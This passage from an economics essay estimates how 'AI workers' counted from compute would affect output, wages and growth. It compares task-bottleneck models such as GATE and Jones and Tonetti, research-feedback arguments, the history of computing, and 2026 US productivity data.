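Hanson distinguishes income per intelligence, which counts both humans and machines, from income per human. When the number of machines grows faster than output, income per intelligence falls, and so do wages. Income per human can still rise rapidly if people keep a constant share of the capital, including the machines.

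The table shows how far wages and average income can diverge if AI doubles the workforce. It sets initial output at 100 and keeps other capital and the human population fixed.

| Who receives the income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 70 | 56.9 |
| Owners of AI workers | 0 | 56.9 |
| Owners of other capital | 30 | 48.7 |
| Total | 100 | 162.5 |

Output per person rises by 62%, but someone who lives entirely on wages loses 19% of their income.

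## From AI workers to growth if AI can do only some tasks

Counting AI workers as part of the workforce makes sense only if they can do any job. If AI can do some tasks but not others, the count can greatly overstate AI's effect, because most products need several kinds of work. A construction firm with unlimited drawings still can't finish more houses than its bricklayers can build.

### Output when every task is essential

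Economists capture this with a production function over many tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, used one in an early model of AI as the latest form of automation. A simple version is:

Output = (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

X is the number of workers on a task, human or AI, and both X and output are expressed as multiples of their levels before AI. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and the elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). When ρ is below zero, every task is essential, and a shortage of any one limits total output.

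Suppose AI workers become unlimited, but people still have to do a share f of all tasks. The highest possible output follows in four steps:

- Before AI, X is 1 on every task, so output is 1.
- On the tasks AI takes over, X becomes infinite. Infinity raised to a negative power is zero, so these tasks add nothing to the average.
- The people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks. The whole human workforce now covers only a share f of the tasks, so X is 1/f on each.
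- The average is f × (1/f)^ρ, or f^(1−ρ). Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives a ceiling of f^((1−ρ)/ρ).

If ρ is −1, the exponent is −2. The ceiling is then 0.1⁻² = 100 times the original output if people still do a tenth of the tasks, but only 0.5⁻² = 4 times if they still do half. At this value of ρ, each halving of the human share quadruples the ceiling, so automating the last few tasks raises it far more than automating the first half.

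These figures assume that machines and buildings grow in proportion to labour. If machines and buildings stay fixed and labour has an exponent of 0.7, the value Erdil and Besiroglu use, the 100-fold increase becomes 25-fold and the fourfold increase becomes 2.6-fold.

### A limited number of AI workers

Now suppose AI can do half of all tasks, ρ is −1, and there are as many AI workers as people. AI workers take one half of the tasks and people the other. Each task has twice as many workers as before, so output doubles. With ten times as many AI workers as people, X is 20 on the AI half and still 2 on the human half:

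Output = 1 ÷ (0.5/20 + 0.5/2) = 1 ÷ 0.275 ≈ 3.6

The last column of the table shows what happens if people cannot change jobs and those in the automated half keep working beside the AI.

| AI workers per person | Output if people can move | Output if people cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 2 |

If people cannot move between tasks, X stays at 1 on the tasks AI can't do, and the ceiling falls to f^(1/ρ). With a tenth of tasks left to people, the ceiling is 10 instead of 100.

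With ten AI workers per person and people free to switch tasks, one more AI worker adds a hundredth as much output as one more person. Wages rise 3.3-fold because human work has become the scarce input. If people can't switch tasks, wages rise 3.6-fold for those whose tasks AI can't do and fall by 99% for the rest.

The bottleneck hardly matters while there are few AI workers. As long as people can move to tasks AI can't do, each AI worker adds as much as a person until AI's share of the combined workforce exceeds the share of tasks it can do. The 91 million AI workers estimated for the end of 2025 would be 2.5% of the combined workforce, so the simple sum would hold if AI could do at least 2.5% of the world's work. If AI could do 30% of tasks, the bottleneck would begin at 1.5 billion AI workers, which we would reach around the end of 2028 if hardware kept growing at its recent rate.

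However, the estimate of 91 million AI workers uses a conversion rate from software tasks, and software engineers are only about 0.9% of employed people. If AI could do only their work, and all tasks counted equally, 91 million AI workers would raise labour input by 1.4% instead of 2.6%, even if every engineer found another job. An unlimited number of AI workers would raise it by 1.7%.

### How strong is the bottleneck?

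Published models use very different values of ρ. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that links computing power to economic growth, uses −0.65 by default and lets users choose anything from −5 to −0.2. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.3, which means a ρ of about −2.3. The table gives the upper limit on output for each value, assuming unlimited AI workers and capital that keeps pace.

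| ρ | Half of tasks left, people move | Half left, people cannot move | A tenth left, people move | A tenth left, people cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 (GATE's default) | 5.8 | 2.9 | 345 | 35 |
| −1 | 4 | 2 | 100 | 10 |
| −2.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 2.7 | 1.3 | 27 | 2.7 |
| −5 (GATE's lowest) | 2.3 | 1.1 | 16 | 1.6 |

Epoch AI took its default from the midpoint of published estimates for the whole economy, which range from 0.45 to 0.87 when expressed as elasticities. Jones and Tonetti argue that these estimates, which measure how easily capital replaces labour, are too high for a task model. The estimates partly reflect firms switching tasks from people to machines, which a task model already counts separately.

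Jones and Tonetti also point to computers. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US private business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. When tasks are hard to replace, an input that becomes abundant earns a smaller share of income, so this is good evidence that ρ is below zero. It is weaker evidence on whether ρ is −0.65 or −2.3, a difference that changes the ceiling 13-fold when a tenth of tasks remain.

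### How GATE turns compute into output

GATE repeats the compute-per-capita calculation for every task. It first works out which tasks AI can do from the compute that went into the largest training run, adjusted for better algorithms:

Share automated = a + (1 − a) × log(C ÷ C₀) ÷ log(C₁ ÷ C₀)

Here a is the share automated at the start, C is the training compute, C₀ is the amount at which AI begins to take over more tasks, and C₁ is the amount needed to automate everything. Each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional share of tasks. If C₁ were 10,000 times C₀, for example, each tenfold increase would automate a quarter of the tasks that people did at the start.

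The number of AI workers then depends on inference:

AI workers on a task = inference compute for that task ÷ compute one worker needs for it

Harder tasks need more compute per worker. A model can do tasks somewhat beyond its training by using more inference compute. If it has a tenth of the training compute a task needs, each worker needs 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

Finally, GATE adds the AI workers to the people on each task that AI can do and combines all tasks with the production function above. The result is the total labour input T. With the default settings:

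Output = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

K is ordinary capital, and A is productivity, which stays constant. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption and investment, and the chips between training and inference, to make people as well off as possible over time. No chip counts towards both training and inference.

### What GATE predicts

In the default simulation of *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), world growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks.

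The ceiling on output helps explain how growth can be so fast while people still do most tasks. If people still do 70% of tasks and ρ is −0.65, unlimited AI would raise labour input 2.5-fold and output 1.8-fold, even without more capital. An economy that reached this ceiling in three years would grow by more than 20% a year. It could not continue at that pace unless AI became able to do more tasks or investors added capital.

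GATE's results therefore depend on how quickly automation arrives, which the planner speeds up by investing in AI. The optimal investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 25 times what the AI industry was on course to invest in 2026. In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely.

Potlogea and Ho then added three conservative assumptions to the model: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors see a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks, and people cannot change jobs. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks. But the first two assumptions reduced initial AI investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%, so even this version assumes far more spending than has happened. The model therefore tests how much bottlenecks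 slow growth once AI investment is very high, but it does not reliably predict when that growth would happen.

The model leaves out other things that could slow growth. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model assumes AI without a body can replace people at every task, though many tasks would also need robots. The model does not include shortages of training data, and it ranks tasks only by difficulty, without separating physical from mental work. It also uses a single, constant ρ to describe how all tasks combine.

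Other omissions could make GATE's growth estimates too low. Technology outside AI never improves in GATE, so AI cannot speed up medicine or materials science. GATE also has no new tasks, which could either create work that only people can do or give AI more to do. Because the planner replaces competing companies, GATE produces no wages or prices to compare with real ones. Epoch AI recommends using the results to understand how the parts of the model interact, not as precise forecasts.

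### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP:

Output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2%. If σ is 0.3, the gain is less than 1%. About a third of GDP goes to mental work, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that automating all of it would raise GDP by only 18% if σ is 0.3.

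This formula is the same as f^(1/ρ), the ceiling when people cannot move to other tasks. It keeps the number of people on the remaining tasks fixed, so the millions of office workers whom AI replaces produce nothing. If they all moved to physical jobs and were as productive as the people already doing them, the gain would be about 48%. Many office workers would be worse at those jobs, so the actual gain is probably between the formula's result and 48%.

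In a similar example from a later article by Jones, replacing all mental work would raise GDP by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the article. The article counts mental work as half of all inputs instead of a third. The formula gives this result with σ at 0.2, a stronger bottleneck that nearly offsets the larger automated share.

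Jones and Tonetti also simulated growth over time, with automation speeding up research as well as production. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. In an updated version that Jones presented in May (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026), the figure is 13%. Incomes then become infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people, in which case growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

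The historical data behind these simulations are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated and when. From its answers, they calculated that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The simulations also assume that the past predicts how soon AI will take over the remaining tasks, which is the main assumption AI optimists dispute.

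In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between the two camps to the importance economists give to weak links. But ρ explains only part of the gap between GATE and Jones and Tonetti. With half of tasks automated and people free to move, their values of ρ give ceilings of 5.8 and 2.7, about a factor of two apart. The larger difference is that GATE automates most tasks within years, while Jones and Tonetti's main simulation takes many decades.

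### Estimates between 0.1 and 9 points a year

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or less than 1% in total. Potlogea and Ho put the corresponding effect on US GDP at less than 2% over ten years.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) explains that Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in output from a small change is the affected tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the cost saving. If AI reduced the cost of tasks worth 5% of GDP by 20%, output would rise by about 1%. Acemoglu also distinguished tasks that are easy for AI to learn, where success is easy to check, from tasks that depend on judgement and context.

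The number of AI workers does not appear in this calculation. More chips raise the estimate only if they make AI cheaper or extend it to more tasks, so the estimate can be low even when there are many AI workers. If fully used, 91 million AI workers who could do any job would add 1.8% to world output, about as much as Acemoglu's upper figure for a decade. But people were using only about 6 million workers' worth of AI output, which would add about 0.1%.

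Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used a similar method but questioned some of Acemoglu's figures, and got a much higher result of 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the formula's inputs, such as how many tasks AI will do and how much it will save. An estimate that fixes the range of tasks in advance will be too low if AI learns to do many more during the decade.

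Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual economic growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. The four inputs to its growth model are how many tasks AI takes over, how easily those tasks can replace others, how cheap AI is, and how concentrated automation is in particular sectors. The estimate covers mental work. The article forecasts that AI research will speed up only modestly at first because computing power limits the number of experiments.

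It also assumes that people remain part of most jobs. Someone has to be legally responsible for an AI's decisions, and a doctor comforts patients as well as diagnosing them. People would therefore manage teams of agents instead of losing their jobs. As AI handles more of the work, the tasks left to people would limit output.

Even the lower end, three extra points of growth a year, would be about eight times the effect of the steam engine, which according to the article added at most 0.38 points a year to productivity growth. Three extra points a year would raise output by about a third over a decade. In Jones and Tonetti's formula with σ at 0.3, that would require unlimited automation of tasks worth about half of GDP. Nine extra points a year would require unlimited automation of tasks worth nearly 90% of GDP. Inference Magazine's range is therefore hard to reconcile with bottlenecks that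 strong, unless people move quickly into the remaining work.

### Physical work

Physical tasks are the most obvious candidates for a lasting bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may still do for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and caring for a confused patient with dementia at night.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this bottleneck to Restrepo's model, in which AI eventually does all essential work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are often hard for machines. Bara assumes that at least one essential physical task remains impossible to automate, however much compute is available. Workers' share of income then stays fixed instead of shrinking towards zero.

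Growth can still be fast under that result. Bara combines mental and physical work with an elasticity of 1 (ρ = 0), so more of one can always make up for less of the other. If each accounts for half of output and AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, output grows by 58% a year (√2.5 ≈ 1.58) with no additional physical work. If ρ were −1, output could never rise more than fourfold. The assumption about ρ therefore matters more here than the assumption that robots will fail.

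Bara's numerical example puts the automation of physical work 92 years away, but this figure is unreliable. The example sets the world's AI compute at 10²² FLOP per year, although the underlying estimate is 10²² FLOP per second, about 30 million times as much. Correcting the unit cuts the wait to about six years. The example also covers only about 500,000 workers. At Bara's figure of 10²¹ FLOP per hour of physical work, matching the hours of all 3.5 billion workers would take about 22,000 times the example's corrected compute. Compute would grow that much in 50 years at Bara's rate of 22% a year, or in 11 years if it grew 2.5-fold a year. Neither estimate includes the time needed to develop and build the robots.

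Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical person around the end of this decade. It argues that robots' learning software now mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the hardware problems left are ordinary engineering ones. Once robots can do the remaining tasks, the elasticity between human and automated work no longer matters, and the post predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

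The logic is sound, because the ceiling disappears as the share of tasks left to people approaches zero, but the date is much less certain. Bayesian Investor bases it partly on rapid progress in mental tasks and claims that the same pattern will hold for physical ones, which Moravec's paradox gives reason to doubt. If robots could do nine-tenths of the world's tasks, the ceiling would still be 27 times today's output at Jones and Tonetti's ρ, or 2.7 times if people could not move into the remaining work.

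## Judging whether the result is a floor, a ceiling or neither

Epoch AI expects the count of AI workers to become a lower bound on AI's economic impact as AI takes on more tasks. But in the same article, it also gives a reason to treat the count as an upper bound. It argues that the 7 million workers OpenAI could run are "peanuts" next to the world's workforce, so even AI that could do any job would not cause explosive growth with the chips of 2025. Whether the count is a lower bound, an upper bound or neither therefore depends on other conditions.

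### When the count is a lower bound

The worked estimate gave 91 million full-time AI workers at the end of 2025, enough to add 1.8% to world output. For 1.8% to be a lower bound, four conditions must hold:

- AI can do enough of the work. Its tasks must make up at least as large a share of all work as AI workers do of the combined workforce.
- The chips are busy. At the end of 2025, people were using about 6 million workers' worth of AI output, which would add only about 0.1%.
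- Buyers value the work at roughly a human wage. Suppose a company gives AI a debugging job that is worth $20 to it. It would never have paid an engineer $50 to $100 for that hour, so the AI adds $20 to output, even though the count records a full hour of an engineer's work.
- The other inputs exist. AI workers need data, equipment and people to act on their results. Syverson (2026), an economist who studies productivity, points out that companies must also train staff, reorganise and design new processes before a technology like AI pays off.

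Small shortfalls compound. If each of the four conditions is 70% met, the 91 million AI workers are equivalent to 22 million (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), and the gain in output falls from 1.8% to about 0.4%.

A lower bound should also start from the bottom of the range, not the median. Epoch AI's median for OpenAI is 7 million workers, and it considers the true number as likely to be below that as above it. The bottom of its range is 400,000 workers, who would add 0.008% to world output if they could do any job.

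If the conditions do hold, the true effect could be far above the count. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which has predicted more than 200 million of them. They estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match one year of AlphaFold's output. At 2,000 hours a year, that is a year's work for 150 million researchers, and the world has about ten million. An estimate based on AlphaFold's chips would have been far lower.

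AlphaFold did not add 150 million researchers' salaries to the economy, because nobody would have paid laboratory prices for most of the protein structures it predicted. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that experiments reveal things about proteins that AlphaFold does not. The example is good evidence that counting workers can miss part of what AI makes possible, but it doesn't show how much that part is worth.

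Counting workers also ignores differences in quality. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move after four world-class players had made suggestions. If AI becomes better than the best people at some kinds of work, no number of ordinary workers will be equivalent to it.

### When the count is an upper bound

The estimate is instead a ceiling when it holds the number of chips fixed and assumes the software is as good as a person at everything. caseymilkweed made this kind of estimate for the chips of 2024. The argument is useful against claims that better software alone could transform the economy within months, because the estimated effect is small even under that assumption.

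An upper bound has to use the highest estimates. If AI workers could do any job, the 300 million at the top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI would add 5.9% to world output. For the world's Blackwell racks, the highest estimate that fits coding agents was 648 million workers, or 907 million after the correction for weekends, and 907 million would add 17.5%. That would be the largest economic event in decades, so an upper bound based on the chips of 2025 rules out much less than the word "peanuts" suggests.

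The upper bound also fails if software becomes more efficient, and it applies only to the chips it counts. The world's stock of AI computing power is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a limit calculated for the end of 2025 would be too low by a factor of more than six by the end of 2027.

The table lists the main assumptions behind the count and how each one biases an estimate of AI's effect on output.

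| Assumption | What often happens instead | Estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do any job | AI does some tasks and people do the rest | Too high |
| Every chip is always busy | Demand is well below capacity | Too high |
| AI work is worth a human wage | Prices fall, and buyers use AI for less valuable work | Too high |
| Equipment and organisations keep pace | Companies take years to adapt | Too high |
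| People whom AI replaces find equally productive work | Some produce less or stop working | Too high |
| One conversion rate fits all work | Translation takes few tokens, and long projects take many | Too high or too low |
| AI only does what people could do | AI also does work that no workforce could | Too low |
| Chips and software stay the same | Both improve every year | Too low |
| AI workers only make goods and services | Some do research that makes everyone more productive | Too low |

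For the coming year, the estimate is probably too high, since companies cannot reorganise quickly and research takes time to affect output. Over ten years, improvements in AI and the results of research could easily make it too low.

### Why research could make a small count matter

An extra researcher may find something that every worker can use from then on, whereas an extra factory or office worker adds to output only once. This is the best reason to think that a small number of AI workers could have a large effect.

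Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers is small compared with the world's workforce, but it equals 70% of the world's ten million researchers and is far larger than the roughly 10,000 employees of the leading AI companies.

To estimate the effect on technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from growth economics:

Growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^φ

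The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 because researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so twice as many researchers make progress 1.7 times as fast. The exponent φ (phi) reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. They set φ at 2.4, based on US data since 1930. Over that period, research effort rose about 20-fold while the pace of progress stayed roughly the same.

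The table applies this model to AI workers who can do everything a human researcher does. It starts from their figure of 1.25% technological progress a year and assumes that the number of AI researchers then grows by 4% a year, the same rate as the number of human researchers.

| AI workers | Gain in output if all do ordinary work | Initial pace of progress if all do research | Gain in output after ten years of research |
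|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 0.14% | 1.5 times today's | 5% |
| 91 million | 1.8% | 5.7 times today's | 39% |

After ten years, the same AI workers add 20 to 35 times as much to output by doing research as by doing ordinary work. This estimate is generous because it assumes that laboratories and equipment expand along with the number of researchers. Even if it is five times too high, the workers still add more by doing research.

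The number of AI researchers could also grow much faster than 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse put growth at 25-fold a year for AI and at most 4% a year for human research effort, which suggests that the total could change suddenly. If AI starts by contributing 1% as much research as people do and its contribution grows fivefold a year, total research effort grows by 8% in the first year, 22% in the second, 78% in the third and more than 200% in the fourth. Fivefold is their conservative rate for the decade after AI matches human researchers.

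In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, research effort has to grow about 600-fold in ten years, or roughly double every year, to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. If it grew fivefold a year, it would rise 10 million-fold over the decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress. Both results depend on AI that can do almost all the mental work in research, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades.

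### When research makes growth speed up

More research leads to more output, which can pay for more research. Whether this loop speeds up growth depends on how strong it is. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the photocopier as an example of a weak loop. The Xerox 914 of 1959, the first successful office copier, saved researchers trips to the library, including the Xerox researchers who were designing the next copier. But it did not lead to ever faster progress in copiers, because each improvement made the next one only slightly easier.

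Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition for a loop that is strong enough in the economy as a whole:

λ/φ + β > 1

Here β (beta) measures how strongly output depends on everything that investors can add more of, including AI workers. The condition follows from what happens when all of these inputs double:

- Doubling the resources for research eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^(λ/φ). Erdil and Besiroglu use a λ/φ of 0.32 for the US economy, so productivity rises by 25%.
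- Doubling the AI workers, machines and buildings that produce goods and services multiplies output by 2^β. If β is 1, output doubles.
- Together, the two effects multiply output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. The economy can then afford more than twice the inputs it had before, so the next doubling comes sooner.

With a λ/φ of 0.32, growth speeds up if β is above 0.68. In today's economy, β covers only capital, which has an exponent of 0.3 in Erdil and Besiroglu's production function, so the loop is too weak to speed up growth. If AI could do every job, β would rise to nearly 1, falling short only because the supply of land is fixed and some minerals are scarce. Growth would still speed up even if such fixed inputs had a combined exponent of 0.3.

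That is a wide margin, but meeting the condition implies only that growth speeds up, not how soon or whether it would reach 30% a year. The condition also leaves out essential tasks that only people can do, which would weaken the loop in research as well as in production.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50%. They think regulation could prevent it, but only if governments maintained strict limits worldwide for a long time, even as the cost of training AI fell and the rewards for using it grew. Davidson's estimate is 30%, even assuming that sufficiently advanced AI exists.

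### Experiments need computing power too

The 7 million AI workers would use all the chips on which OpenAI serves its customers, so comparing them with 10,000 employees can overstate how easy AI research is to speed up. If OpenAI used only a tenth of those chips for research, it could still run 700,000 AI researchers, 70 times the staff of all the leading companies.

Those researchers would also need chips for their experiments. Inference Magazine argues that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not researchers. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing power.

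By a rough calculation, the shortage of chips for experiments could become severe. The five leading developers had 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half of these were for research, each of the 10,000 employees had about 300 on average. Adding 700,000 AI researchers without more chips would leave about four for each.

Running AI researchers can slow research down if it takes chips away from experiments. The Gemini researcher's guess implies that research speed is proportional to compute^0.7, so ten times the compute makes research about five times as fast. Using half of the experimental chips to run AI researchers would then cut the speed to 0.5^0.7, or 62% of what it was. To break even, the AI would have to make each remaining experiment 1.6 times as useful. Inference Magazine concludes that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human, a company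 should run no copies.

That conclusion is too strong, because a company can instead use chips that currently serve its customers. Inference Magazine guesses that AI companies use about 60% of their computing power to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. Moving a sixth of the customers' share to AI researchers would give them as much computing power as all the experiments use, without cancelling any experiments. The company would lose some revenue, but it might accept that if the research was valuable enough.

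Choosing better experiments would also help. Inference Magazine itself expects AI researchers to become worthwhile once they can predict which experiments will succeed better than the best people can. Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), says that much AI research consists of small training runs that test new methods before a company uses them in a large one. It cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If that applies to small runs too, the same chips can test about three times as many models of a given ability each year as the year before.

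MacAskill and Moorhouse cite studies of software in which doubling the research effort more than doubled performance. They think AI research done by AI is about as likely as not to keep accelerating without more chips. This seems reasonable given how little direct evidence there is. METR's NanoGPT runs, where experiments took up most of the budget, suggest that chips are the main constraint, but they cover only one problem.

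Other sciences depend on even slower experiments. Drug trials take years, and particle physics needs expensive machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the overall pace of progress is an average across fields, and that mathematics, computer science and computational biology could move much faster with little laboratory work. But an average is the right measure only if progress in one field can make up for slow progress in another, and better mathematics will not replace a drug that is still in trials.

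They also consider a version of their model in which most of the remaining research consists of steps that must be done in sequence. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort, and ten times the effort makes progress 2.7 times as fast instead of 5.6 times. At fivefold annual growth in effort, this version gives about 70 years of progress in a decade, even though it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That is much less than 300 years but would still be extraordinary.

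For now, AI does not meet the basic requirement of doing research on its own. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a widening gap between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, where anyone with the right training can check a proof. But when Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

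### What happened with arithmetic

Machines have already replaced people almost completely in arithmetic. In 1909, the Burroughs company, which sold adding machines, compared a clerk adding columns of figures by hand with the same clerk using a machine. The machine cut the time from nine minutes to one and a half. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) uses this test and records of more than 200 devices to trace computing's progress from pencil and paper to modern computers.

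Nordhaus defines one unit of computing power as the speed of a person calculating by hand, who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. He compares early machines by how fast they add, and later ones by standard sets of more complex tasks. By 2006, performance had improved on manual calculation by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version, found that the computing power available for a given amount of money or labour had risen by a factor of 1 trillion to 5 trillion since 1900, or 30% to 35% a year.

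We can count computing power in worker-equivalents. For what one clerk cost in 1900, an employer a century later could buy at least as much arithmetic as a trillion clerks could do. If the number of workers in every job had risen a trillion-fold, the production function with a labour exponent of 0.7 would imply about 250 million times as much output. But Jones points out that US growth has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years, a rate at which output per person rises about sevenfold in a century.

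Using wages gives an equally absurd result. The clerk in the Burroughs test earned $8 a week, so a trillion clerks at that wage would cost $416 trillion a year, about four times today's world GDP, even before adjusting for a century of inflation. Calculation became so cheap that people now use it for things nobody would have paid a clerk to do, and most sums are worth almost nothing.

A large count of AI workers does not give a lower bound on AI's economic effect if those workers can do only a narrow range of work. If a trillion clerks could only calculate, the economy would run out of uses for more calculations long before it had employed them all.

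Steady growth doesn't prove computers had little effect, because ideas have become harder to find and growth might have slowed without computers. Nordhaus also leaves out software, networks and other things that computers need to be useful, and these improved more slowly than raw speed. Once businesses had learned to use computers and the internet, US productivity growth rose to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, about twice the rate of the 2010s.

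The comparison fails if AI keeps learning new kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti estimated that 87% of US business productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no additional tasks after 1950, even with the machines they already used improving at their actual pace. Most of the growth came from using machines for more tasks. Adding machines did not take over the rest of accounting work, but AI models have gone from answering simple questions to writing software within a few years.

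Computers also could not design better computers without people. If AI can do most of that work, it could create a loop in which better computers speed up research into still better ones, which automating arithmetic never did. The history of computing is therefore strong evidence against using compute per capita alone, but weak evidence about AI that can do most jobs. The steady economic growth of that period is also easier to explain now than it would have been to predict. Conversable Economist asks whether anyone in 1970 who knew that computing would become 100 million times cheaper would have forecast another half-century of 2% growth.

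### Data centres and AI labour in the economy of 2026

AI affects GDP through companies' spending on data centres and through the work that AI does. The count of AI workers is an estimate of the work alone, so a forecaster checking it against GDP has to separate the two effects.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate the effect of investment in data centres and the equipment inside them. This investment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, it was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to US output, so it raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The rise in share prices that came with it also encouraged people to spend more. Together, the extra investment and the higher share prices raised GDP by about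 0.6%.

These gains would exist even if the chips never did any useful work, and they could disappear quickly. Using a simulation, Furman estimates that if the building boom ended and the gains in AI shares vanished, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. The simulation leaves out any productivity effect, which Furman calls "debatable and not large".

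The spending adds more than 0.3% of US GDP to world output, because the imported equipment counts towards the output of the countries that make it. This effect may last for years. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) reports that data centres could require investment of 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032. A rise in GDP over that period would therefore not confirm the number of AI workers.

| | Building data centres | Work done by AI |
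|---|---|---|
| How it raises GDP | Companies and shareholders spend more | The same people produce more |
| Furman's estimate for the US so far | 0.3%, or 0.6% with share prices | Roughly 0.5% since 2019 |
| If investment stopped | The gain would disappear | Existing chips could keep working |

Furman gave the 0.5% as a rough figure to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in July 2026. If AI workers were divided among countries in proportion to GDP, the United States would have 25 million. If those workers were always busy and could do any job, they would raise output per person by about 12%, which is much more than Furman's figure.

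According to Syverson, US output per hour of work has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. Over four years, the difference adds up to about 3%. Even if AI caused all of it, the effect would be only a quarter of what the full count implies. The count of what the chips could do is therefore not a lower bound on the economic effect of AI in 2026.

A count based on actual use gives a better estimate. The US share of the 6 million AI workers in use would be about 1.6 million, or 1.2% of full-time workers, enough to raise output by 0.8%. That is fairly close to Furman's 0.5%, but it depends on the assumption that an AI worker uses 8 million tokens per workday. At 800,000 tokens, the gain would be about 8%, far too large to be missing from productivity statistics by chance.

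AI probably accounts for only part of the faster growth. Syverson notes that it began while AI investment was still small and many people were changing jobs and starting businesses after the pandemic. Industries that used AI more had a larger rise in their contribution to productivity growth, but the relationship was weak enough to be a coincidence. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a small number of industries account for most of the gains and that AI adoption explains little of the overall change.

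Output per hour also rises when workers have more equipment. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* reports that a measure adjusted for equipment and other resources has grown only modestly. This matters for the count because, if AI workers were replacing people on a large scale, output should rise by more than the extra equipment explains.

Official statistics may understate the early effects. When a company pays staff to redesign its work around AI, their wages count as a cost, but the better organisation they create does not count as output. Measured productivity therefore looks too low at first and too high later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Syverson and two colleagues found that with earlier technologies, this early understatement could last more than ten years and the total error could exceed 10%. An error of that size could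 in principle hide the missing gain. But it would have to build up within about four years, and Carollo and colleagues find that most US companies still use AI very little or not at all.

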